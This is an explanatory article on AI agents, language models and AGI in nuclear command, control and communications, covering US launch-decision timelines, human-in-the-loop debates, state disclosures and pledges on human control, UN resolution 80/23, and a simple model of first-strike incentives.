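# Agentic AI and Artificial General Intelligence in Nuclear Deterrence

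## Nuclear deterrence, command systems and AI agents

Nuclear deterrence is the effort to prevent an attack by making sure the attacker would suffer unacceptable damage in return. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Each has a deterrence posture, which consists of its forces, the plans and alert levels for using them, and what it tells other states about when it would use them. Each also has a command system that watches for attacks, advises the leadership and carries its orders to the forces. Armed forces have run parts of these systems on computers since the 1950s. Newer AI could do much more of this work, including some that now requires human judgment.

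The United States is the example here because more is public about its procedures than about anyone else's. Other states' systems differ, sometimes a lot.

### Striking second

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that deterrence depends on the forces that can still strike back after an enemy attack, now usually called a second-strike force. Many Western commentators in the 1950s believed that war between two nuclear powers had become close to impossible once both had the bomb. The journalist Richard Rovere thought that a Soviet attack would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and America had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would almost certainly never reach their targets. Even if they were kept in hardened shelters at ten separate sites, each would have about a one in a million chance of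 surviving the attack aimed at it.

According to Wohlstetter, such a force must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive an attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses and destroy its target. The command system has to deliver that decision, because leaders cannot use the surviving missiles if they cannot send orders to them.

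American nuclear forces differ in how well they would survive an attack. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) judge submarines on patrol to be highly survivable and note that bombers can move if warning comes early enough. Land-based intercontinental missiles sit in silos and cannot be moved, though sensors can detect an attack on them before it arrives. A president might therefore feel pressed to act quickly if the enemy began a large counterforce strike, which is an attack on weapons and command systems meant to prevent or limit retaliation. Acting quickly would mean launching on warning, or firing in retaliation on sensor evidence before the enemy's warheads land.

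That pressure directly affects crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that it must. It also affects escalation control, the ability to end a conflict and keep it from growing beyond what leaders intend. Command systems matter to both as much as weapons do. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that adversaries would have a powerful incentive to strike early if they thought a clever first strike could make the American arsenal unusable.

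### Always and never

The command system, which specialists call NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), includes people as well as machinery. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that grew over decades without a single design. It lists the five functions the Pentagon assigns to NC3: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces, and managing them day to day.

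A nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use, however badly an attack has damaged the system, and that they never go off by accident or without that order. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that helps meet one demand can make the other harder to meet. If a government lets field commanders fire when they lose contact with the capital, an enemy can no longer disarm it by killing its leaders, but a confused officer can start a nuclear war. Electronic locks known as permissive action links stop a thief or a rogue crew from using the weapons, but they add another step that has to work after an attack.

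According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an extreme preference for "always" can lead a state to adopt a dead hand, a system that launches retaliation, or passes on the authority to launch, if an attack destroys the leadership. The Soviet Union's Perimeter is the best-known example.

Using AI involves the same trade-off. Software that reroutes an order around jammed links makes the order more likely to arrive, but someone who corrupts that software might be able to block a real order or send a false one.

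### From warning to launch

According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile launched from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine closer to shore could take perhaps half that. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) warns that some submarine-launched and hypersonic weapons would leave only minutes.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes how the 30-minute case would run, timed from a Russian launch. Within about a minute, infrared satellites detect the plume of the rising missile and transmit the data to several command centers at once. By minute 4, warning teams at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, and at Strategic Command, responsible for the US nuclear forces, must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the threat. Medium confidence is enough to notify the president.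 Officers then connect whichever advisers they can reach to a conference call. At about minute 9, the head of Strategic Command spends roughly a minute briefing the president on the threat, the options and the likely casualties, and recommending a response.

Ground radars do not detect the missiles until between minutes 10 and 15. Chambers and colleagues describe a rule that two independent sources, working on different physical principles, must confirm an event before it counts as a viable threat. On Blair's schedule, the president is already deliberating when the radar confirmation arrives.

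The president has until about minute 17 to choose. Blair notes that some advisers may not have joined the call in time, and that those who have will only listen unless the president asks for their views. The options come from plans that military staff prepared in advance, though a president with more time could ask for a new plan. The president alone decides, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service.

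To authenticate the order, the president gives the Pentagon's war room an identifying code. The war room then sends the crews a message about half the length of a tweet, containing the chosen option, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews check it against codes they already hold. Land-based missiles start leaving their silos at minute 22, and the first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30. American submarines can wait until minute 35 or later to begin firing because they are hidden at sea. The checks on the message matter because, in one exercise Blair knew of, Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

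By this count, the president has seven or eight minutes. A submarine-launched missile that arrives in 15 minutes would land before the launch order went out in Blair's timeline, so either every step has to be shorter or retaliation comes after the first explosions.

Analysts disagree about how much this timetable matters. Chambers and colleagues think officials would go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out responses, so the usual picture of a straight, fast path to launch is misleading. They add that a president can always decline to use nuclear weapons, and that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. Even a president who lost some land-based missiles would still have submarines, and Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, points out that current policy allows the United States to "ride out" an attack and answer later.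 A critique from the Carter administration, in records released by the National Security Archive (2019), had already argued that a president could decide within minutes but that policy should not require it.

They are probably right that nothing forces a launch. But a president who is inclined to launch can do so, and the time available limits how much anyone can check first.

### What software could do at each step

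Conventional automation follows procedures that engineers fixed in advance. Hays traces it to the SAGE air-defense network of the 1950s, which used large computers to process radar data. Later radars filtered out clutter automatically, and the warning satellites of the 1970s distinguished missile plumes from background heat.

Decision support is software that gathers, interprets or ranks information and options for a human decision-maker. Much of it doesn't use AI. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can do the reading and writing, such as summarizing reports or answering an officer's questions about them.

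An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and choosing its own intermediate actions. Many agents are built around a language model, so whether a system is an agent often depends on what people let the software do. An analyst might give a language model ten satellite reports and get back a summary. If the analyst instead asks an agent whether another country's missile launchers have left their garrison, the agent might search several databases, request new images, write a program to compare them with old ones and file a report, without anyone choosing those steps.

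Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that would match people at most intellectual work, and a superintelligence would exceed them. "Agent" describes how a system works, while "AGI" describes how capable it is. A fairly limited program can therefore be an agent, and an AGI could in principle do nothing but answer questions.

The table lists what each kind of software could do during a warning like the one above. States disclose little about which of these capabilities they use.

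| Step | Conventional automation | Language model as decision support | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Filters the data and flags a possible launch | Explains the alert in plain words and finds similar past ones | Points other sensors at the launch site and tests the first one for faults |
| Assessment | Calculates the missile's track and likely impact area | Summarizes intelligence on the adversary's recent behavior | Searches for evidence for and against an attack, choosing what to look up next |
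| Conference | Connects the callers and displays the data | Drafts the briefing and answers advisers' questions | Updates the briefing and selects which new reports the participants see |
| Choice of option | Retrieves prepared plans and estimates casualties | Compares the plans and describes how the adversary might react | Builds new options, simulates the results and revises them |
| Authenticated order | Checks codes, then formats and encrypts the message | Compares the drafted order with the option that the president chose | Finds working links when jamming or damage cuts the usual ones |
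| Launch | Unlocks weapons on valid codes and runs the firing sequence | Has little to add, beyond explaining a fault to the crew | Monitors weapons and reassigns targets; without a human check, could fire |

Systems similar to some of those in the table are already in development. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software from the defense company Northrop Grumman that classifies an object as a missile or not by its speed, shape and altitude, and is meant to reduce false tracks. Hays reports that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has been developing autonomous agents to defend networks against cyberattack. Chambers and colleagues report that by 2019 the Air Force was leading work on a tool to show a president the situation visually, since the conference would probably rely on voice or video calls.

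Better tools in the first two rows could allow more time for a decision. Hays argues that if AI made the warning data clearer sooner, more people could confer for longer before anyone had to choose. But Agahi distinguishes detecting a launch, which software may do well, from deciding whether the launch is an attack, which takes political and military context that the software may lack. Dumbacher adds that good training data for an early-warning model is hard to produce. There are no recordings of a real large nuclear attack to train on.

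In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, expects it to be much harder to enforce what agents must not do than to direct them toward a task. A rule against sending launch orders is easy to write, but it is less clear how to write one against leaving an inconvenient report out of a briefing when the agent's job is to select reports.

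### In, on and out of the loop

Most proposals for keeping AI safe in this setting rely on a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve a specified action before it can happen. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human *out* of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can stop it. Feaver told the senators that fully automatic launch has been technically possible for decades and that every generation of strategic leaders has thought it foolhardy.

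Much depends on what is "specified". The president is in the loop for the launch order, but nobody approves each radar return that a filter discards. One command system can have people in the loop at some steps, on it at others and out of it at the rest. The time available for review also matters. An officer with 40 seconds to review what an agent did over six hours is formally on the loop, but in practice can do little except trust the agent or switch it off.

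Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook contrary evidence, can also make approval a formality. Shanahan expects it to be worst when time is short, the evidence is ambiguous and people are under extreme stress, conditions that broadly match those in minutes 4 to 17.

### The systems that feed NC3

Much of what a president would know in a crisis comes from outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems: from intelligence agencies, cyber units that watch for intrusions, and the sensors and networks of conventional forces. Shanahan writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering" number of other systems across the services feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. Examples include Project Maven, the Pentagon program that applies computer vision to surveillance imagery, and language models that staff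 use for mission analysis. Nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading.

The boundary is also blurred in the hardware. The AEHF communications satellites have passed the strict certification required to carry nuclear orders, but Hays notes that they mostly handle conventional traffic. New warning satellites are entering service in large numbers without that certification, and Hays asks how much weight their data should get in deciding whether to wake the president. A ban on AI inside NC3 would not affect most of this.

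One safeguard against false alarms depends heavily on these outside systems. Chambers and colleagues explain that human analysts judge a warning partly by the international situation. Signals of a massive attack look like a malfunction in a quiet week but like a real attack in the middle of a war.

Suppose that an AI agent at an intelligence agency has spent that week tracking an adversary's mobile launchers and has misread a routine exercise as preparation for war. A language model condenses the agent's reports into one paragraph for the morning briefing and omits the caveats. Then a satellite fault produces a false launch signal. The analysts would normally have doubted it, but they report medium confidence because it fits what they read that morning, and the conference begins. The radars may still expose the mistake, if they report in time and the president waits for them. If not, the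 president chooses from a list of options that another program has ranked, reads out the code, and personally approves a launch against a country that has not attacked. A better agent might have recognized the exercise and given the analysts a reason to distrust the satellite.

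## What nuclear-armed states disclose and promise

Public documents do not settle whether any state already runs systems like the ones in that example. Governments' accounts of how their nuclear forces use AI are scattered and often vague. Their promises to keep people in charge are short, and they differ more than they first appear to.

### What SIPRI found in three countries

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers three of the nine nuclear-armed states. The United States publishes far more official documents than China or India, so Saalman also used technical journals, news stories and industry reports to allow a fair comparison. The study sorts the systems by what AI might do in them, such as guide missiles, combine sensor data, run simulations, analyze satellite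 images, coordinate drones, predict faults or manage the warhead stockpile.

Saalman's survey includes systems with the "strongest potential" for AI, whether or not their use of it is confirmed. It is a good guide to which systems could use AI, but much weaker evidence that they do. The evidence behind individual entries varies a lot. China's DF-26 missile is included because pattern recognition would help it hit moving ships. The H-6N bomber "may have some level of AI inclusion". The survey also covers "nuclear-related" equipment, including surveillance drones, uncrewed submarines and commercial imaging satellites.

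The best evidence on China comes from contracts. In August 2020 the Strategic Support Force, then the Chinese military's space and cyber branch, ordered software to analyze geographic data. That November it reportedly ordered an AI platform to give early warning of cyber threats, not missiles. The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on using AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which are harder to track than ordinary warheads because they maneuver in flight. Such prediction is close to the task of missile warning, but research at an academy is far from an operational system.

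Other entries are less reliable. Saalman reports that a Chinese satellite using AI tracked the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in May 2022, but cites a news article from the month before. China's AI discussions do not mention its submarine-launched missiles, the JL-2 and JL-3. None of the contracts above is for software that would recommend or order a nuclear strike.

China's official publications also explain little about how its nuclear command works. A study for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, which Saalman cites, places nuclear authority with the Central Military Commission, through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. According to the study, orders would probably go directly from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands. A Chinese government white paper of November 2025 lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response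 among the capabilities China is building, but gives no technical detail.

Chinese scholars write more freely. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when they distrust each other. It also raised the concern that American AI might find mobile missile launchers and so weaken China's ability to retaliate. Much of this literature draws on Western publications and describes American systems, so it is better evidence of what concerns Chinese analysts than of what the Chinese military has built.

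India's main official account of its nuclear command is a short press release from 2003. Only a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. A 2022 defense ministry report on military AI covers topics from autonomous weapons to supply chains but never uses the word "nuclear". Saalman describes a concerted refusal by India's UN envoys to discuss the subject, though this is based on interviews from 2018.

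The clearest Indian disclosure is about manufacturing. In February 2025 the director of a government missile laboratory said the laboratory was using AI to streamline production of several missile types, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. India also flies French-built Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons. Saalman reports that these fighters have an accelerator from the French company Thales that processes aerial images up to 100 times faster than earlier models.

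Saalman found far more official material for the United States than for any other country. The survey links AI to diagnostics for nuclear communications equipment, B-52 bomber maintenance, stockpile management and tests of uncrewed aircraft that could fly alongside nuclear-capable ones. In March 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, released a strategy for using AI to design, manufacture and certify parts and to monitor the stockpile as it ages. The national laboratories use OpenAI's models. Most of this is engineering work that is many steps away from a launch decision.

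AI can also affect a state's deterrence posture without being used in its command system. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that AI, better sensors and autonomous systems could help an enemy find American missile submarines, which analysts usually consider the safest part of the force. It suggested exploring road-mobile missiles as a supplement. This is only a proposal so far, but it shows how fear of another state's AI could lead a state to build different weapons.

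### How far the Pentagon has got

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in a written statement quoted by Saalman that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said it needed data scientists with AI expertise and platforms that could handle several levels of classified information. He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that much of that adoption was still to come.

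Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, appeared before the same committee a year later. In his opening remarks, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026), he listed five changing threats: cyberattack, weapons against American satellites, interference with radio signals, new kinds of missiles and trouble in the supply chain. He did not mention AI. That is weak evidence of a change in priorities, because opening remarks last only a few minutes and much of the detail goes into written statements and closed sessions. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that at Strategic Command's annual symposium, Correll did include AI and autonomous systems in a list of what the Pentagon is integrating as it modernizes its forces.

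Old equipment competes with AI for attention. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, Davis (2026), who leads the Air Force's bomber and missile command, told senators that the president relies on nuclear command systems "built on Cold War-era architecture". Davis also counted 410 age-related risks that could affect the availability of the Minuteman III missile, which has been on alert for 55 years. Engineers who have to keep such systems running may well see AI as a problem for later.

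Asked in June 2026 whether nuclear AI was a Pentagon priority, the defense analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp similarly said it was "clearly taking a back seat" (*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, 2026). Some work continues, including on AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack, but the department is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It has used AI for intelligence and planning in recent operations in Iran.

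This fits the testimony. But nuclear command also relies on intelligence and planning, so giving nuclear AI a low priority will not keep AI out of the information a president receives in a crisis.

### The other six states

Saalman's survey does not cover Russia, Britain, France, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. An earlier SIPRI study examined the subject by country, but it was published in June 2020, before language models were widely used.

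Russia inherited the Soviet dead hand, Perimeter, whose design predates modern AI. It has also developed self-steering weapons. At the March 2026 hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Roger Wicker, said that Russia stocks autonomous nuclear-powered torpedoes that can cross an ocean. In the ChinaTalk podcast transcript *Nukes and AI*, former State Department official Chris McGuire recalls long-standing American concern that such a weapon, the Poseidon, could cause an accident or an escalation. But an autonomous torpedo is a way to deliver a warhead, so its existence is not evidence that software has any part in deciding when Russia would launch one.

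The public record on Britain and France covers their promises more than their use of AI. Saalman mentions that France has upgraded its Mirage aircraft with AI for targeting and reconnaissance. The Rafale carries France's air-launched nuclear missile, so any AI in its imaging equipment would count as nuclear-related in the survey's broad sense. This does not show how a French president would receive warning of an attack or give an order.

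Very little reliable information is public about AI in the nuclear forces of Pakistan or North Korea. Israel does not acknowledge that it has nuclear weapons, so it cannot openly describe the software that supports them. Based on what is public, any of these three states could be using AI heavily in its nuclear forces or not at all.

### The wording of the promises

The United States, Britain, France and China have made public statements about human control of nuclear decisions. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, includes pledges from only these four states, with none from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

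The table compares the main texts, along with an understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that US officials described in November 2026.

| Promise or demand | What it covers | Whom it binds | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | The US executive branch, until it changes the policy | Whether officials still repeat it to Congress |
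| Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" | Each government, by its own policy | Whether their published policy still includes it |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Neither state legally | Whether both still affirm it |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "Relevant weapons systems" | China, by its own policy | Very little, since China has not specified which systems are relevant |
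| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | All nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI | No state legally | Whether states publish the policies it calls for |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | "Major military actions" of any kind | Unclear | Nothing until the two sides explain it |

### How much "informing" covers

The American sentence is the most detailed of these, and it seems to have drawn little debate. McGuire worked on AI policy at the White House in 2021 and suggested that the United States rule out AI for decisions on nuclear use. A government commission on AI had recommended much the same that spring. Defense Department officials found the idea odd because they could not see why anyone would want to let AI make those decisions. By McGuire's account, the sentence got into the review almost because they "had bigger fish to fry".

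Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, adds that the policy appeared in a paragraph on the risk of unintended escalation. He considers it the first official government policy of its kind among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as having nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France).

The review promises a human "in the loop" in all cases for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision, as well as those critical to executing it. The scope of this promise depends heavily on the word "critical". If it covers any step that could change what the president believes about an attack, a person must approve the output of the filters that discard radar returns and of any language model that summarizes intelligence for the morning briefing. If it covers only the final steps, a person must brief the president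 and people must carry out the order, which American procedure already requires. The promise would then apply to almost none of the uses of AI in this field.

McGuire reads the commission's recommendation fairly narrowly, and calls it "profoundly wrong" to treat it as a ban on AI in NC3, as people sometimes do. McGuire wants AI throughout the command system, especially in early warning, with the president keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons. Once a nuclear war has begun, McGuire expects leaders to delegate many choices, perhaps including some decisions to use more weapons, and expects AI to make some of them. That is hard to reconcile with the policy sentence that begins "in all cases" and extends to decisions about ending nuclear use. Either the policy is stricter than McGuire, one of its early advocates, thinks is practical, or its wording is less strict than it appears.

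Vaddi raises a related problem with "executing". A president could approve a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region could then find and attack the individual launchers. A human would have made the decision, but nobody would have approved each strike. The 2022 wording could be read as either permitting or prohibiting this. Vaddi says that no American nuclear delivery system has this kind of autonomy now, and places the question perhaps 30 years in the future.

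For conventional weapons, a Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and deliberately avoids the word "loop". Michael Horowitz, who helped draft the directive, argues that the word falsely implies that a person supervises a weapon continuously from launch to impact. A State Department advisory board urged the government to resist the phrase "human control" for the same reason. American officials still speak of human control and a human in the loop when they discuss nuclear weapons.

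Saalman points out that this complicates matters for equipment that has both conventional and nuclear roles. A B-52, for example, can carry either kind of weapon. If the same software helps plan both kinds of mission, its developers have to decide which standard to meet, or apply the stricter one throughout.

Britain and France adopted their versions in 2022, according to Vaddi. They promise human "control and involvement" for actions critical to informing and executing the decision. "Control" may require more than approval at one point, since someone can approve a recommendation without having much control over how it arose, while "involvement" could require less. Like the American text, theirs covers work that precedes a decision and leaves unclear which actions count as critical.

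A posture review states executive policy, so a later administration can replace it. Cotton repeated the 2022 sentence almost word for word in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term. The administration did not publish a posture review that year, and Saalman concluded in February 2026 that the old position was uncertain, though nobody had explicitly overturned it. Wicker complained at the March hearing that the newer National Defense Strategy treated nuclear threats with far less urgency than they deserve.

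In January 2025, Trump revoked an executive order on AI safety that addressed the danger of AI helping someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Revoking it did not change the policy on who decides to launch American nuclear weapons.

### China's two formulas

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had worked for about two years to get a statement from China. The two governments' first meeting on AI, in May 2024, had ended without a joint statement.

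The result covers much less than the American policy because it applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, not to the work that informs it. China could let AI assess warnings, rank options and draft the order without breaking this promise, as long as a person made the choice. Saalman adds that China's definition of human control remains unclear. Vaddi describes the text as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of one meeting rather than an agreement. That still counts as a success, given how rarely China is willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

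A year later, China's arms control white paper said that people should "take the ultimate responsibility" in military uses of AI and that "relevant weapons systems" should be under human control. The English version adds a new phrase, "human primacy". China had used nearly the same wording about weapon systems in a position paper at the UN in December 2021, before the statement with Biden.

Saalman treats the white paper as a return to a broader formula, and as a sign that China's position may be ambiguous or changing. The new text could apply to any weapon, but it does not mention nuclear weapons in this context. It also covers only weapon systems, which may not include an intelligence model or a program that ranks options. China has not withdrawn the 2024 statement, so both could be in force, but it is unclear whether China still makes a specific promise about nuclear decisions.

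China has also stayed out of most of the wider efforts to set rules. It did not endorse the 2023 US-launched declaration on responsible military AI, which 60 countries support, or the 2024 *Blueprint for Action*, which 63 countries support. The *Blueprint*, from an international summit on military AI in South Korea, emphasizes human control over nuclear weapons use. India did not endorse either document. In May 2025 it told a UN group that human judgment and oversight are essential for autonomous weapons, but it did not specifically address nuclear weapons.

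### Congress and the General Assembly

A law would be harder to discard than a posture review. In April and May 2023, members of both parties introduced a bill in the House and Senate to prohibit federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control". The bill never became law, and it covered only systems that launch by themselves, which no official was proposing to build. Lawyers and military specialists still disagree about what makes human control "meaningful".

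Congress used softer language in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, declaring it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This puts the principle in statute, but a statement of policy does not cut off funding or create a penalty. The provision also deals less with AI that shapes what the president knows.

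Resolution 80/23 has the widest scope of these texts. The General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI, so the resolution covers early warning and planning. In the preamble, the Assembly expresses concern about distorted decisions, less time to respond, automation bias and hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact).

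The Assembly also urges "nuclear-weapon States" to publish policies explaining how they will put human control into practice, and to inform other governments voluntarily, where national security allows. In diplomacy, "nuclear-weapon States" normally means the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which case the request to publish would not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The demand for human control is not limited to those five, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

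The draft passed its first vote on November 6, 2025, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The count was 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, with the United States and Russia both opposed, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reports a vote of 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, apparently the full Assembly's vote on December 1. All the nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026) in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

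Four of those states had already made their own promises, and their votes do not prove that they have abandoned them. The resolution covers whole command systems, while even the American promise covers only actions critical to a president's decision. The resolution's preamble also calls eliminating nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government could object to either point and still intend to keep people in charge of a launch. However, the states with nuclear weapons would not endorse even a nonbinding text with a request to explain how they would do so.

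The United States said it opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which the committee passed on the same day, because the text risked leading to a system of global governance with centralized control over a critical technology. It had supported a similar resolution in 2024. According to the United Nations, the full Assembly adopted the new resolution by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voting against it.

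Mennesson and Harjani still see resolution 80/23 as a useful platform for talks, while *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, emphasizes how rivalry and uneven commitments limit it. The resolution's most practical effect so far may be the procedural step of putting the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

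### Talks in 2026

The broader resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that they were the first UN gathering on the subject. Separate negotiations on autonomous weapons ended in November with a plan for more talks and no firm commitments, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Those negotiations did not concern nuclear command.

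The United States and China made more progress with each other, at least on paper. At a White House summit in September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted new restrictions, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI.

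Bessent's fuller remarks leave the scope of the understanding uncertain. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" by "SI", and then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. "SI" stands for superintelligence, but the Trump administration uses the term for advanced AI in general, so the understanding need not be about machines that exceed human abilities.

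A nuclear launch would certainly be a major military action, so the Shenzhen understanding seems to overlap with the 2024 statement and extend the idea to conventional war. But Bessent's account does not mention the work that informs a decision, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. When governments have not written down a commitment in detail, each can decide later what it meant, so few actions would clearly break it.

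At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine of those states boycotted the conference. None of them belongs to the treaty, which is separate from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

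### Classified systems and actual practice

Governments keep the most relevant facts secret because an adversary who knew which model helped assess missile warnings, and how much weight officers gave it, would have a good idea of what to attack or deceive. Vaddi calls each military's integration of AI "a well-kept secret". Published documents may therefore leave out the most important uses. They may also advertise uses that do not yet work, since companies want contracts and armed forces want to look advanced.

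Secrecy makes some comparisons misleading too. The United States dominates Saalman's official evidence partly because it publishes budgets, doctrine and testimony. The number of documents mostly reflects how much each government discloses, so it is poor evidence that the United States has put more AI into its nuclear forces than China.

Practice can also drift from policy without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a command center adopts a program that summarizes warning data, and the center's rules require an officer to check the original data before reporting. The program is right for 18 months. Officers on busy shifts start reading only the summary, and new officers learn from them to do the same. The written policy has not changed, and an official could truthfully tell Congress that a human remains in the loop.

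Traditional arms control does little to verify how states use AI in nuclear decisions. Satellites can count silos and inspectors can count missiles, but a program's role in a decision is not physically visible. Verification of the weapons themselves has also weakened. Senator Jack Reed told a March 2026 hearing that, with the end of the New START treaty, the United States and Russia had no framework to regulate their nuclear forces for the first time in half a century.

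Governments could still exchange useful information, such as which decisions need human approval, how they test the software that supports those decisions, or what officers do when it fails. The General Assembly asked for something like this in resolution 80/23. The government receiving this information would have to take most of it on trust. Even an inspector allowed into the command center could watch an officer approve an alert without knowing whether the officer had examined the evidence or simply accepted what the screen showed.

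## How AI could make a nuclear crisis more or less stable

AI affects a nuclear crisis by changing what each side knows, what it can do to the other and how long it has to decide. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks AI came to nuclear forces too recently for anyone to make even a weak empirical claim about its effect, and finds reasonable arguments both that it increases stability and that it reduces it. But each argument depends on causal claims, some of which can be tested.

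The arguments also concern different systems. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes between AI inside NC3, AI that shifts the balance between nuclear forces, and AI in conventional systems entangled with nuclear ones. According to the study, the risk in each case depends on which tasks people still perform, whether the AI is a single point of failure, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

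### The arithmetic of striking first

Suppose a government expects a loss of *a* if it strikes first, *b* if the enemy strikes first, and 0 if there is peace. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to an enemy strike. Waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *b*, while striking has a loss of *a* whatever the enemy was planning. The government therefore does better by striking if *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

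If *b* is 100 and *a* is 60, striking first makes sense only if the government thinks an enemy strike is more than 60% likely. Suppose AI then helps it find more of the enemy's missiles, so that fewer would survive to retaliate and *a* falls to 30. The threshold drops to 30%, and striking first would make sense for a government that thinks an enemy strike is 40% likely, even though the enemy's intentions haven't changed.

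Making either side's forces harder to destroy would help, because it raises the same fraction. If the enemy's forces are harder to destroy, *a* rises, and once *a* reaches *b*, striking first never leaves the government better off, however frightened it is. If the government's own forces can survive an attack, it loses less by waiting. If that lowers *b* from 100 to 75 while *a* stays at 60, the threshold rises from 60% to 80%.

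The formula leaves out negotiation and leaders who would refuse to start a nuclear war at any odds. Nobody knows a real government's *a* or *b*. The formula is still useful for working out whether a change would make a crisis more or less stable.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out a fuller version in the 1950s. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may suspect that the other is about to shoot out of fear. Such fears seem bound to reinforce each other until someone fires.

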